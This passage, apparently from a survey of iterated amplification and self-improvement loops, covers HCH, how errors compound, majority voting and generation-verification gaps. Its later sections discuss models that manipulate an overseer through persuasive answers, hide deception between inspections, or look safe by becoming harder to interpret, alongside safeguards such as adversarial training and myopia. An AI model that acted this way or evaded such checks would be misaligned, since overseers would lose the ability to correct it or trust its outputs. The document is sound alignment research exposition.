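They compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, which trained the same kind of model on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed none and used only the thousands of example decompositions in the table. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

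Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer required running X and H′ between three and ten times, which took about as much computation as training X on that answer roughly ten times. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so training didn't take longer.

To keep training stable, the copies of X that answered subquestions used an average of X's parameters over about the last 1,000 batches, much like a target network. Early experiments suggested that this helped, and it didn't noticeably slow learning.

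The problems also got harder as X improved. Training started with problems of size 8 and increased the size whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers. H′ and X produced those answers, which might be wrong, so this step didn't need correct answers either. H could also answer "?" when X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, and the program excluded these cases when calculating the percentage. Otherwise X could have moved on to harder problems just by learning to predict "?".

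### Learning without an answer key

Christiano and colleagues argue that a person has to be involved because the only objective is implicit in how that person coordinates the copies of X. In their experiments, nobody gave X the correct answer to σ⁵(1) or scored its answer, so the loop did learn without an external objective. But the arrows and the two rules together determine the answer to every question, even though working it out from them is slow.

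This is why X's early mistakes disappeared. The answers for second and third powers came entirely from primitive questions, so X couldn't affect them. Once X had learned those, the answers for powers four to seven were right too, and so on up to 63. Correct answers spread from the simplest questions to the hardest, much as a reward at the end of a chain of states spreads back through the value estimates.

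This would fail without the primitive questions. Suppose H had to ask X even for single steps, and X answered 3 to everything. Then σ²(1), σ⁵(1) and every other power would come out as 3. X's answers would satisfy both rules, so training would never change them. Like the reward in temporal-difference learning, the primitive questions rule out answers that are merely consistent with one another.

The shortest-path program also compares possible answers. To find the first step from x towards y, it gets one suggestion from X, then a second either from X or by picking a neighbour of x at random. It checks that both are next to x. If they are, it gets distances from X and keeps the point closer to y. (The published steps appear to contain a slip here, since they measure distance from one of the suggestions instead of from y.) This is a small search, and the program's author chose "closer" as its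 standard. There is still no external objective, because the distances come from X, but the program includes an explicit rule for telling better answers from worse.

The experiments therefore show that a loop can use reliable facts and valid rules for combining them, both supplied from outside, in place of correct answers. They don't test the more ambitious part of the claim, that the model can learn a person's goals from how that person splits up questions. In all five tasks, mathematics determines the right answer, and any valid way of splitting the question leads to it.

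The transit plan is different because the answer can depend on which question a person asks first. Suppose one design saves 20,000 commuters five minutes a day, and another gives 500 people without cars a way to reach a hospital. Someone who starts by asking how much time each design saves may prefer the first, while someone who starts by asking who is cut off may prefer the second. Neither has made a mistake, and X would learn the priorities of whichever person it trained with. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgements along with the skills it needs. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks, or whether a model could learn from real decompositions, which would be messier.

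Part of their argument that people can do it is that organisations often achieve more than any individual. In some ways, copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no conflicting interests and can work one after another if the task can't be done in parallel. The loop can also work even if the teamwork is very inefficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the loop can still train X on the improved answers and start again from there.

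### Where the loop would end up

Suppose we start with a model that never answers anything. Amplifying it gives a human working alone. Amplifying that gives a human who can consult humans working alone, and each further round adds another level of people to consult. In "Capability amplification", Christiano argues that, under fairly simple assumptions, this sequence approaches a fixed point, which further amplification would not change. The human and the rules for working together determine that fixed point. In practice, training only approximates it, because the model is a neural network that may fail to learn what the amplified system does.

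The ideal version is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018) defines it as a person who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. The result is an endless tree of copies of one person, each able to question the copies below. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes HCH as one model of what a good answer is, namely the answer a human would give with more thought and resources.

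If each person has a day and can ask ten questions, even a ten-level tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together work for about three million years. When a reader asked what such a tree could do, Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could also pass around references to larger pieces of work. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader doubted it because a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

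Nobody in the tree ever has more than a day, so to write a good textbook on general relativity, the group would have to write clear sentences about a theory that no member understands. If the people in the tree can't do this, then by Christiano's argument, amplifying the model with the same rules won't produce the textbook either. So the rules limit what the model can learn. They set how long each person works, how many questions they can ask, what tools they have and what they can pass on to each other.

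Some information may stay out of reach under any rules. Christiano imagines that a person's brain stores an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every string of 0s and 1s. The only way to find an answer is to read the person the string, one digit per second. If the procedure lasts a day, nobody can find the answer for a string longer than 86,400 digits, however many rounds the loop runs. This doesn't matter if the answers are noise. If they describe the person's values, Christiano thinks the model could manage with a rough understanding and learn more later. He worries most about information on how to act effectively, because a competing model that had it might win.

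This is a disadvantage compared with a loop like AlphaGo Zero's, which can learn from game results. A tree of humans can draw only on what its members know, look up or work out.

The fixed point may not be unique either. If every subquestion is simpler than the question it came from, the splitting eventually reaches questions that people can answer alone, and there is only one possible result. In the permutation task, the power roughly halves each time, so the splitting must end. But if a person can pass a question on unchanged, it may be passed on forever. A reader suggested that HCH could then settle on a message that persuades anyone who reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that there could be several solutions and said that developers would have to rule out the bad ones rather than trust the method to find the right one.

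Go doesn't have this problem. Readers commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that every simulated game has a winner, while a chain of questions may never reach such a definite result. One reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero was more likely to be stable and said this concern was part of the reason for the experiments.

X can be trained to approximate HCH by predicting what the human would say after consulting X, as in the 2018 experiments, or by producing the answer the human would rate highest after consulting X, as in approval-directed bootstrapping. Christiano suspects that only the second method can make full use of a powerful learning algorithm. With either method, a person who is cautious about what to accept from X may get a less capable system, but one more likely to reflect that person's judgement.

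### Summarising books with human labellers

In the best-known test with real people, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Their program divided a book into about 200 short passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, then groups of the results, until it had a single summary of the book.

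Human labellers supervised every level. They wrote example summaries and later chose the better of two summaries written by the model. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. At the higher levels, labellers worked from the model's summaries instead of reading the book. Having them read the book would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

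Wu and colleagues evaluated the result on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book-review website. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse and often read like lists of events.

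A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first group summary, did about as well as one trained at every level. This is encouraging for amplification because it suggests that a model can apply what it learns from small questions to much larger ones. But the extra training at the higher levels, where the method was supposed to help most, brought no clear benefit, and the last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

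Splitting a book into passages also loses context. The model summarised one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks for a character's hand, as a marriage proposal because it couldn't see from the rest of the chapter that he wanted to dance. In a mystery novel, an early detail may matter only because of something the author reveals at the end. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned way of splitting the text might help with some of these problems, but perhaps not with a theme that develops through many small hints, each too minor to include in a summary.

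Their experiment differs from iterated amplification in three ways. Labellers judged the model's outputs, so the loop had a human score in addition to a decomposition. A fixed program, not a person, decided how to split the text. The experiment also left out the last distillation step, training a model to summarise a book in one go, because this would have required the model to read far more text at once than GPT-3 could. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models can help people supervise long tasks, but it doesn't show that a loop could do without human judgements.

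Amplification requires that a person with a model's help do better than the model alone. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people assisted by an unreliable language model answered questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The improvement step can therefore work with a real person and an unreliable model, at least for one round.

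### Who does the splitting

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and points to evidence that reasoning models can learn to split up tasks themselves. Letting them do so would save a lot of human work, but it would also remove the part of iterated amplification that contains the objective. If the model chooses the subquestions and decides how to combine the answers, something else has to determine what counts as a good answer.

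The term "iterated distillation and amplification" is now also used for methods that may not involve human decomposition. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) reported using the technique to train five language models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and claimed that they beat the best open models of the same sizes on most standard tests. VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* describes the technique as using more computation to find better solutions and then training the model to reproduce the improved reasoning. That description would fit almost any self-improving loop, including expert iteration. Later in 2025, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* gave the main aim as a training signal that isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence. The models' test scores don't show whether human decompositions are enough to guide a loop, because VentureBeat's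 description doesn't specify what separates better solutions from worse ones.

### Composed answers as training data

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. In each round, a model answers the parts of a harder problem, a fixed rule combines the answers, and the model trains to solve the whole problem directly. Nobody checks the combined answers against correct ones. The paper compares this method with direct self-training, in which the model trains on its own attempts at the whole problem.

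They started with small networks and three artificial tasks. In one, the network had to find a route through a grid of rooms. It first learned to cross a single room. It then trained for 12 rounds on longer and longer chains of up to 13 rooms, using routes made by joining its own routes for each room. A network that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms after training. One that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

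Shin and colleagues' addition task shows what happens when the rule is wrong. The rule splits long numbers into blocks, adds the blocks separately, and writes the results side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, because 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, which gives 3377. But for 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405. The network improved at first and then got worse. When they removed every sum with a carry between blocks, it kept improving and also learned to solve the kind of sum they had removed. They think it had learned to carry within blocks and applied the same skill between them.

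Removing bad examples didn't help in the third task, where the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The rule joins two strings and keeps the longer of their two runs, so it gives four for 01111 and 11200, although the joined string has a run of six 1s. With such cases removed, the network never trains on a joined string whose longest run is longer than those in its parts. When the joined run was three symbols longer than either part's longest run, the network's accuracy was close to zero. The network can therefore fail to learn part of the task even if every remaining training answer is correct.

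Shin and colleagues also give a condition for when composed answers are better than direct ones. Let ε be the share of training examples with a mistake in at least one part, ξ the share for which the rule would be wrong even if all the parts were right, and ρ the model's error rate when it answers the same problems directly. Composed answers are more accurate whenever

ε + ξ < ρ.

For example, if 10% of examples contain a mistake in some part and the rule fails on 5%, at most 15% of the composed answers are wrong. That is much better than direct self-training if the model gets 40% of the whole problems wrong, but if it gets only 12% wrong, the condition doesn't guarantee an improvement.

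Direct self-training made little progress on the two more realistic tasks, while composed answers clearly helped. In the first task, Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote chains of text-processing commands. It had learned 119 commands individually and then trained on chains of two to four. On chains of two to six commands, its accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in training chains, 73% when it had seen one of the commands only alone, and 46% when it had seen all of them only alone.

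The second task used questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that supplies the steps for answering each question. For example, to answer what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first has to identify that person (George III) and then find the year he died (1820). In the first round, 45% of the composed answers from the 2-billion-parameter model were correct, compared with 65% from the 9-billion-parameter model. Both models improved, but the smaller one improved less. Accuracy on four-step questions rose even during the first two rounds, when the models trained only on two- and three-step questions.

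Training on composed answers, even if some are wrong, can also help a model start learning from a checker by making its correct answers common enough to be rewarded. Shin and colleagues trained a small network to apply five operations in a row to a string of letters, with a reward only for a correct result. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the network never produced a correct result, so it got no reward and learned nothing. After brief training on composed answers, only 77% of which were correct, it solved some of the problems and then improved steadily through reinforcement learning.

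## How errors accumulate in iterated amplification and what could correct them

In iterated amplification, a model trains on answers that a human produces with the model's help, so its mistakes can end up in its own training data. In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner contrasted this with Go, where "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the learned policy tied to reality. A model that predicts a human who consults that same model might instead settle on any self-fulfilling prediction.

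Christiano agreed with Steiner in a reply, calling AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general. Steiner later withdrew part of his objection. He had pictured the model searching for self-confirming outputs, but he found the analogy with Go much closer once he realised that the "tree" meant splitting a task into smaller ones.

Another commenter suggested that the questions are grounded too, because a human answers those at the bottom of the tree without consulting a model. The reply was that this holds when a human supplies training data but not when the model simulates the process. Unlike a simulated game, a simulated tree of questions has only the model's own answers at the bottom, unless the program can look up the correct ones, as it could in the 2018 experiments.

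### How small errors multiply

Imagine that every answer depends on two correct subanswers, down through six levels. The answer at the top then rests on 2⁶, or 64, basic answers. If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53.

A model that gets 1% of simple questions wrong would get nearly half of the hardest ones wrong. If it got only 0.1% of simple questions wrong, it would get about 6% of the hardest ones wrong. These figures assume that a single mistake ruins the result, which is true of arithmetic but not of every task. For example, a transit plan can still work if its estimate of passenger numbers is slightly wrong.

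Distillation adds errors of its own. Let a_d be X's accuracy on questions that need d levels of splitting, and suppose that training spoils 1% of the answers at each level. Then

a_{d+1} = 0.99 × a_d².

Even if the basic answers are perfect, so that a_0 = 1, six levels leave an accuracy of 0.99⁶³, which is again about 53%.

Christiano and colleagues saw errors accumulate mildly in their permutation task. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. The errors didn't grow out of control, though. Amplified answers to the easiest questions quickly approached 100% accuracy, so the levels above had reliable answers to build on.

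Distillation can also remove random errors, just as a classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. But X will learn a recurring mistake as part of the task. The arithmetic above therefore overstates how much random errors accumulate, though it is about right for systematic ones.

Errors in real models can accumulate faster than independent errors would. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) measured the test error of small fine-tuned language models, including Qwen-1.5B and Gemma-2B, and found that it can grow faster than linearly with the number of reasoning steps. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 9.6% over 10 steps and 18.2% over 20, which is less than double. The paper's finding suggests that early mistakes make later steps worse.

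### Reliability amplification

Christiano had anticipated this problem in 2016. Combining many calls to a model makes it more capable but less reliable, so he proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to bring the error rate back down. The simplest version asks three copies the same question and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the wrong copies agree with one another, the majority is wrong with probability

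3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 10%, this is 2.8%. A loop could alternate the two procedures, first splitting a question into two parts and then voting on the combined answer:

| Error rate at the start | After combining two answers | After a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 27.8% | 18.8% |

If the starting error is below about 11%, voting removes more error than splitting adds, and the error shrinks with every round. Above that, the error grows. Voting also increases the error on any question the model usually gets wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

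Reliability has a price, because copies that spend their time checking each other have less time to think about the question. Christiano expressed the trade-off as a condition. Let each round of capability amplification add Δ′ to the model's ability and multiply its error rate by R′, and let each round of reliability amplification subtract Δ from its ability and divide its error rate by R. The combination makes progress if

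Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, if splitting doubles the error rate and voting cuts it to a quarter, one vote offsets the errors from two splits. For ability to grow overall, the vote must reduce it by less than the two splits increase it. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some procedure would meet this condition, but he wasn't sure.

A simple majority vote also requires copies that can give identical answers. This makes it better suited to calculating 17 × 24, which has one correct answer, than to writing a contract, which can be done well in many ways. Christiano describes a case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies can't agree on one of the good answers, a vote can't bring the error rate below 1%. In his version, three copies therefore discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve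 of. This works if sound copies are better than chance at recognising a sound proposal.

Long projects are harder still, because three copies may have three different plans, and choosing one copy's first step commits the others to a plan they don't fully understand. If that copy fails, the other two can't take over. The scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, because a malicious copy much cleverer than the rest could sway the discussion even when outnumbered.

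*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a related method for tasks with clear steps. Its system, MAKER, gives each step to a separate language model call and corrects errors at every step. A task this long needs some such correction, because even with a one-in-a-million error rate per step, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is only 37%. MAKER also discards outputs whose structure suggests a higher risk of error, particularly of errors that several calls might share.

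### Errors that copies share

The 2.8% figure depends on the copies making their mistakes independently. But copies of one model have the same parameters, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the others. Suppose each copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from trick questions that every copy gets wrong. The majority of three is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and a majority of a thousand would still be wrong 5% of the time.

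*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. Let S stand for the circumstances that all the voters share, and p(S) for the chance that a voter is right in those circumstances. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Shared circumstances that make voters less accurate, but still right more often than not, only slow the vote down. Circumstances that make most of them wrong set a floor that no number of extra voters can lower. Correlation also limits how much a large committee is worth. If n voters have a correlation of γ, their vote share varies as much as that of

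n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Arranging the votes in levels, as a tree of questions does, doesn't help either. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who report to three leads, each of whom can pass on only a majority verdict. By its formula, if each worker is independently wrong 10% of the time, the final verdict is wrong 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for a single vote among all nine, because the leads' verdicts leave out how close each vote was. Both arrangements fail if all nine workers make the same mistake.

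Even different models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain some of the shortfall, but it doesn't easily explain the agreement on wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more with each other when they are wrong. If that also holds for copies of one model, voting would help less as the loop made X more accurate.

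*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when language models judge other models' outputs. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, and no single voting rule worked best for every pattern of shared errors. The paper proposes using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule. For iterated amplification, this would require some answers checked by other means, but the method was meant to work without that kind of outside information on hard questions.

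### Damage and repair

A loop doesn't need perfect distillation if the next improvement step corrects the errors that distillation introduces. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, uses AlphaGo Zero to illustrate what this requires, separating a Go program's capability from its alignment, meaning how far it optimizes for winning. A program could search skilfully for positions that its value network rates highly for arbitrary reasons, and so be highly capable at something other than winning.

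AlphaGo Zero faces this risk when its network overrates a bad position, until the results of further play correct the estimate. After the network is retrained to imitate the search, it is slightly less capable and less aligned than the search. The program still improves because each round of search and play corrects more errors than retraining introduces. Mennen concludes that in iterated amplification, too, the next amplification step must correct any alignment problems that distillation causes.

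We can put this as a simple equation. Let x_t be the amount of error after round t, c the share of it that survives amplification, and δ the error that distillation adds. Then

x_{t+1} = c·x_t + δ.

If amplification removes half the error each round (c = 0.5) and distillation adds 1 percentage point, the error settles at 2 percentage points. If c is above 1, for example because every answer needs two correct subanswers and nothing checks them, the error grows until the equation no longer applies.

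In Go, the results of games keep c low. Mennen expects the human overseer to do this in iterated amplification, but the human sees only X's answers, not the facts behind them. If X says that salt is more soluble than sugar, the human can catch the mistake by asking for both figures, but may have no other source to check a misleading description of a proposed policy against. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that whoever summarises information for the overseer can push them towards almost any decision, even with true statements. It describes the loop as "taking a random walk in the space of minds", with imperfect local criteria guiding each step.

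A commenter replied that this criticism leaves out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's plan. A corrigible model accepts correction, or even helps with it, and tries to keep its user in control. If X remained corrigible, it wouldn't have to learn a person's values exactly, because people could fix its other errors later. In terms of the equation, corrigibility would keep c below 1. The commenter added that this might not work, since corrigibility could be as hard to learn as values.

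### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, made the most detailed criticism of the scheme, and Christiano answered it point by point. One of Yudkowsky's objections concerns the lack of an outside score. He imagines a neural network that picks slightly better Go moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, lets it run for another 200 steps, and repeats the process. If the original network stops improving after a certain point, so will its successors, because they get no outside signal of whether they are playing better or worse.

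Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time. This argument applies to the limit but not to the errors that accumulate during training. Even if ideal deliberation would lead to a good answer, a loop that loses accuracy in each round might not reach it.

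Yudkowsky also argues that a system made of well-meaning parts needn't be well-meaning. If good people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what it computes. Christiano replies that his argument doesn't assume that well-meaning parts guarantee a well-meaning system. He thinks a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing, so he wants to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing such optimisation.

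That answers the objection as stated, but it replaces one assumption with another that also needs support. When a later critic accused Christiano of claiming to have removed all such pressures, he replied that removing them was his goal and listed several that could still arise. One was competition between patterns of thought that spread from person to person in the tree, such as messages that persuade their readers to repeat them.

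The third dispute is about imperfect copies. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, which Yudkowsky considers the most promising part of the plan. But he thinks exact imitation is harder than outperforming the person. Building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one whose moves an expert can't tell apart from that player's. If the copy is inexact, its output may contain something nobody asked for. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals, which a test of whether it solves the cube wouldn't reveal.

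Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic. He said he relied instead on an amplified overseer to detect hidden side effects, and on other techniques to look for the rare situations in which the model might fail badly. The overseer would be smarter than the model it checks and able to see something of how that model works. He called both tasks hard problems and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

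This last reply relies on induction, in which a trustworthy overseer in one round produces a trustworthy model, which then helps form the overseer for the next. But an overseer that misses one serious flaw can pass it on to the system that is supposed to find later flaws. By this argument, the scheme could tolerate imperfect imitation only if the checking is already very reliable.

### Imitation and approval

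How quickly an undetected flaw spreads depends partly on the method of distillation. In imitation, the amplified system answers a question Q with y*, and training raises log π(y*|Q), the log-probability that X gives the same answer. In reinforcement learning, X proposes an answer y, the amplified overseer gives it a score R(y), and training raises log π(y|Q) in proportion to that score. This reward is only a proxy for the answer's quality.

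Imitation and reinforcement learning respond differently to an unreliable overseer. Suppose the overseer fails at random 1% of the time. A perfect imitator will also fail 1% of the time. In reinforcement learning, random failures mostly average out. If the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1, an action that deserves 0.1 will receive at most 0.109 on average, so the agent will still prefer one that deserves 0.9. Christiano pointed out that approval training therefore has some reliability amplification built in.

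But reinforcement learning is worse if the overseer's mistakes depend on the answer. Suppose that one in 10,000 of X's answers is bad but so persuasive that the overseer always gives it full marks. In 100 attempts, X has about a 1% chance of producing such an answer. In 100,000 attempts, it almost certainly will. Training then makes the answer more probable, so it earns reward more often. This can happen without X intending to deceive the overseer. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that when an overseer provides the feedback, exploiting the overseer becomes part of the training objective.

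*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares imitation with approval training. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, imitation approaches HCH, the endless tree of humans consulting one another. Approval training leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models that each maximise the approval of the level below, and it is much harder to guarantee anything about this tree. The models may offer ideas that no person would have thought of, which would make the system more capable, but they may also offer ideas that merely sound convincing.

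Hubinger notes that one way to get HCH back is to have the human decide on an answer before seeing the model's, then score the model on how closely its answer matches the human's. This removes the reward for persuading the human, but the model also gets no credit for ideas better than the human's own.

Imitation isn't automatically safe either, because the imitated behaviour may include a search for approval. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a hypothetical human who asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the human likes. The distilled model learns to produce acceptable plans quickly, and after a few more rounds of the same selection, it could become very good at manipulating the human. Still, imitation applies only as much selection as the human's procedure contains, while reinforcement learning keeps selecting for as long as training lasts.

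In the 2018 experiments, the trained model, X, learned only by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use a learned reward, which could reward X for exploiting its overseer. The experiments don't show whether the loop would stay stable in that case.

### Safeguards during training

Hubinger's proposals add checks to the basic loop. In intermittent oversight, a human with help from the current model inspects the model in training every time its target changes. The human looks for catastrophic behaviour and deception, using attacks designed to provoke failures and tools that reveal what is happening inside the network. This overseer is at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate, but the model may find a more efficient way of doing the same work and become stronger than its targets. It could also learn to hide its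 deception between inspections.

A simpler property that rules out deception may be easier to check for. Hubinger suggests myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, regardless of the consequences, so it has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later goal.

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains it to behave better on them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* targets models that perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some input after release. In Hubinger's version, the amplified overseer estimates the probability of a catastrophe throughout training, and the model learns to reduce that estimate while also learning to imitate. This could steer the model away from deception before it becomes deceptive. But the overseer's estimate is another proxy, and the model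 may learn to look safe by becoming harder to understand.

The search for failures is also never complete. Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A day of searching would turn up 16 failures, and a thousand days only 26, while a widely used system might run into many more. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, an early test on language models, roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure. Its researchers called the work exploratory, and one reader objected that real robustness would need an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

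Fresh human data is the remaining safeguard. Iterated amplification already needs a steady supply to keep H′, the model that imitates the human, up to date, but Hubinger notes that the human doesn't have to take part every time. H′ can stand in for the human on a fixed share of questions, or whenever it is confident. The second option saves more work, but the human then sees only the questions where H′ is unsure, and not the ones where it is confidently wrong. If the questions for the human were chosen at random instead, they would include some of those errors. This would help only if the human could recognise the mistake, and the human still relies on X for the subanswers.

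## Why a model can learn from its own judgement and where the gain stops

Many training loops for language models have neither an answer key nor a person who splits up the questions. The model writes several answers, judges them itself, and trains on the ones it rates highest. It isn't obvious why this should help, since we might expect a model that can tell which answer is right to give that answer in the first place.

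A model can learn from its own judgement partly because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. To find two factors of 8,633, a person may have to try two dozen divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Another reason is that the most common of many answers can be more reliable than a single answer. If a model asked for 17 × 24 gives the correct answer, 408, in 45% of attempts and 398 in 30%, the most common of a hundred answers is correct about 95% of the time.

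### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model gains from its own judgement. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, which in mathematics is its accuracy. The model also scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight w(y), such as 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

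f_w(y) = f(y)w(y) / Σ f(y′)w(y′),

and the generation-verification gap is J(f_w) − J(f).

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 correct and 28 wrong, so 46% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 30% of all answers, a gap of 16 percentage points. If it accepted 60% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. If it accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, the gap would be negative, and training on the accepted answers would make the model worse.

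Training then has to reproduce the improved distribution. If distillation loses at most ε in quality, the new model improves by at least the gap minus ε. The model's answers also have to vary, because choosing among identical answers can't raise quality.

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and chose base models partly because developers had already put some newer models through a self-improvement step. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In one method, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". In others, the model wrote a short justification followed by a score or a verdict, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

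These are the results for four Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems, using written justifications and scores from 1 to 10:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest gain possible on that question, averaged over all questions. Unlike the plain gap, it grows with model size. The plain gap stays flat because a model that is already right 82% of the time has little left to gain. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises with pre-training compute, possibly in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

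This pattern depends on the judging method. When the score was the probability of "Correct", a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model lost 5.6 points at one threshold. Even with written scores, the 7-billion-parameter version had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion-parameter one, and models trained to follow instructions didn't always fit the pattern.

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. The gap was larger when the judge was stronger and smaller when the writer was stronger, because a stronger writer's mistakes were harder to detect. In a self-improving loop, the writer and the judge are the same model, so better writing makes the judge's task harder in every round. Combining judging methods helped somewhat. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, keeping only answers that passed three methods gave a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single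 method.

### Where the gap is missing

Very small models may not judge well enough to gain anything. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 11% of GSM8K questions correctly. Using its own judgement lowered that figure in six of the eight settings that Song and colleagues tried, and never raised it by more than half a percentage point.

Larger models gained almost nothing on trivia. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, but selecting among its answers raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a novel can't work out the answer by checking its own guess.

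On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, self-judgement raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but most other models gained nothing. This is surprising because checking a finished grid takes far less work than filling one in, at least for large puzzles. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen many examples of mathematics being checked in their training data, but few of sudoku. A model that can't verify its answers therefore doesn't benefit from a task being easy to verify in principle.

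Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the result on trivia in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models throughout training. Every model learned to recognise a correct answer before it could produce one. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognise them.

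The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could judge an answer someone else supplied, whereas a self-improving loop can select only from answers the model writes itself. If the model can recognise a cure but never names it, the loop cannot select that answer. Self-judgement may still help with half-learned or half-forgotten facts that the model occasionally produces.

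Recognition can also preserve errors. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A loop that relied on this judgement would have no basis for rejecting the old answer if it came up again.

### What happens over repeated rounds

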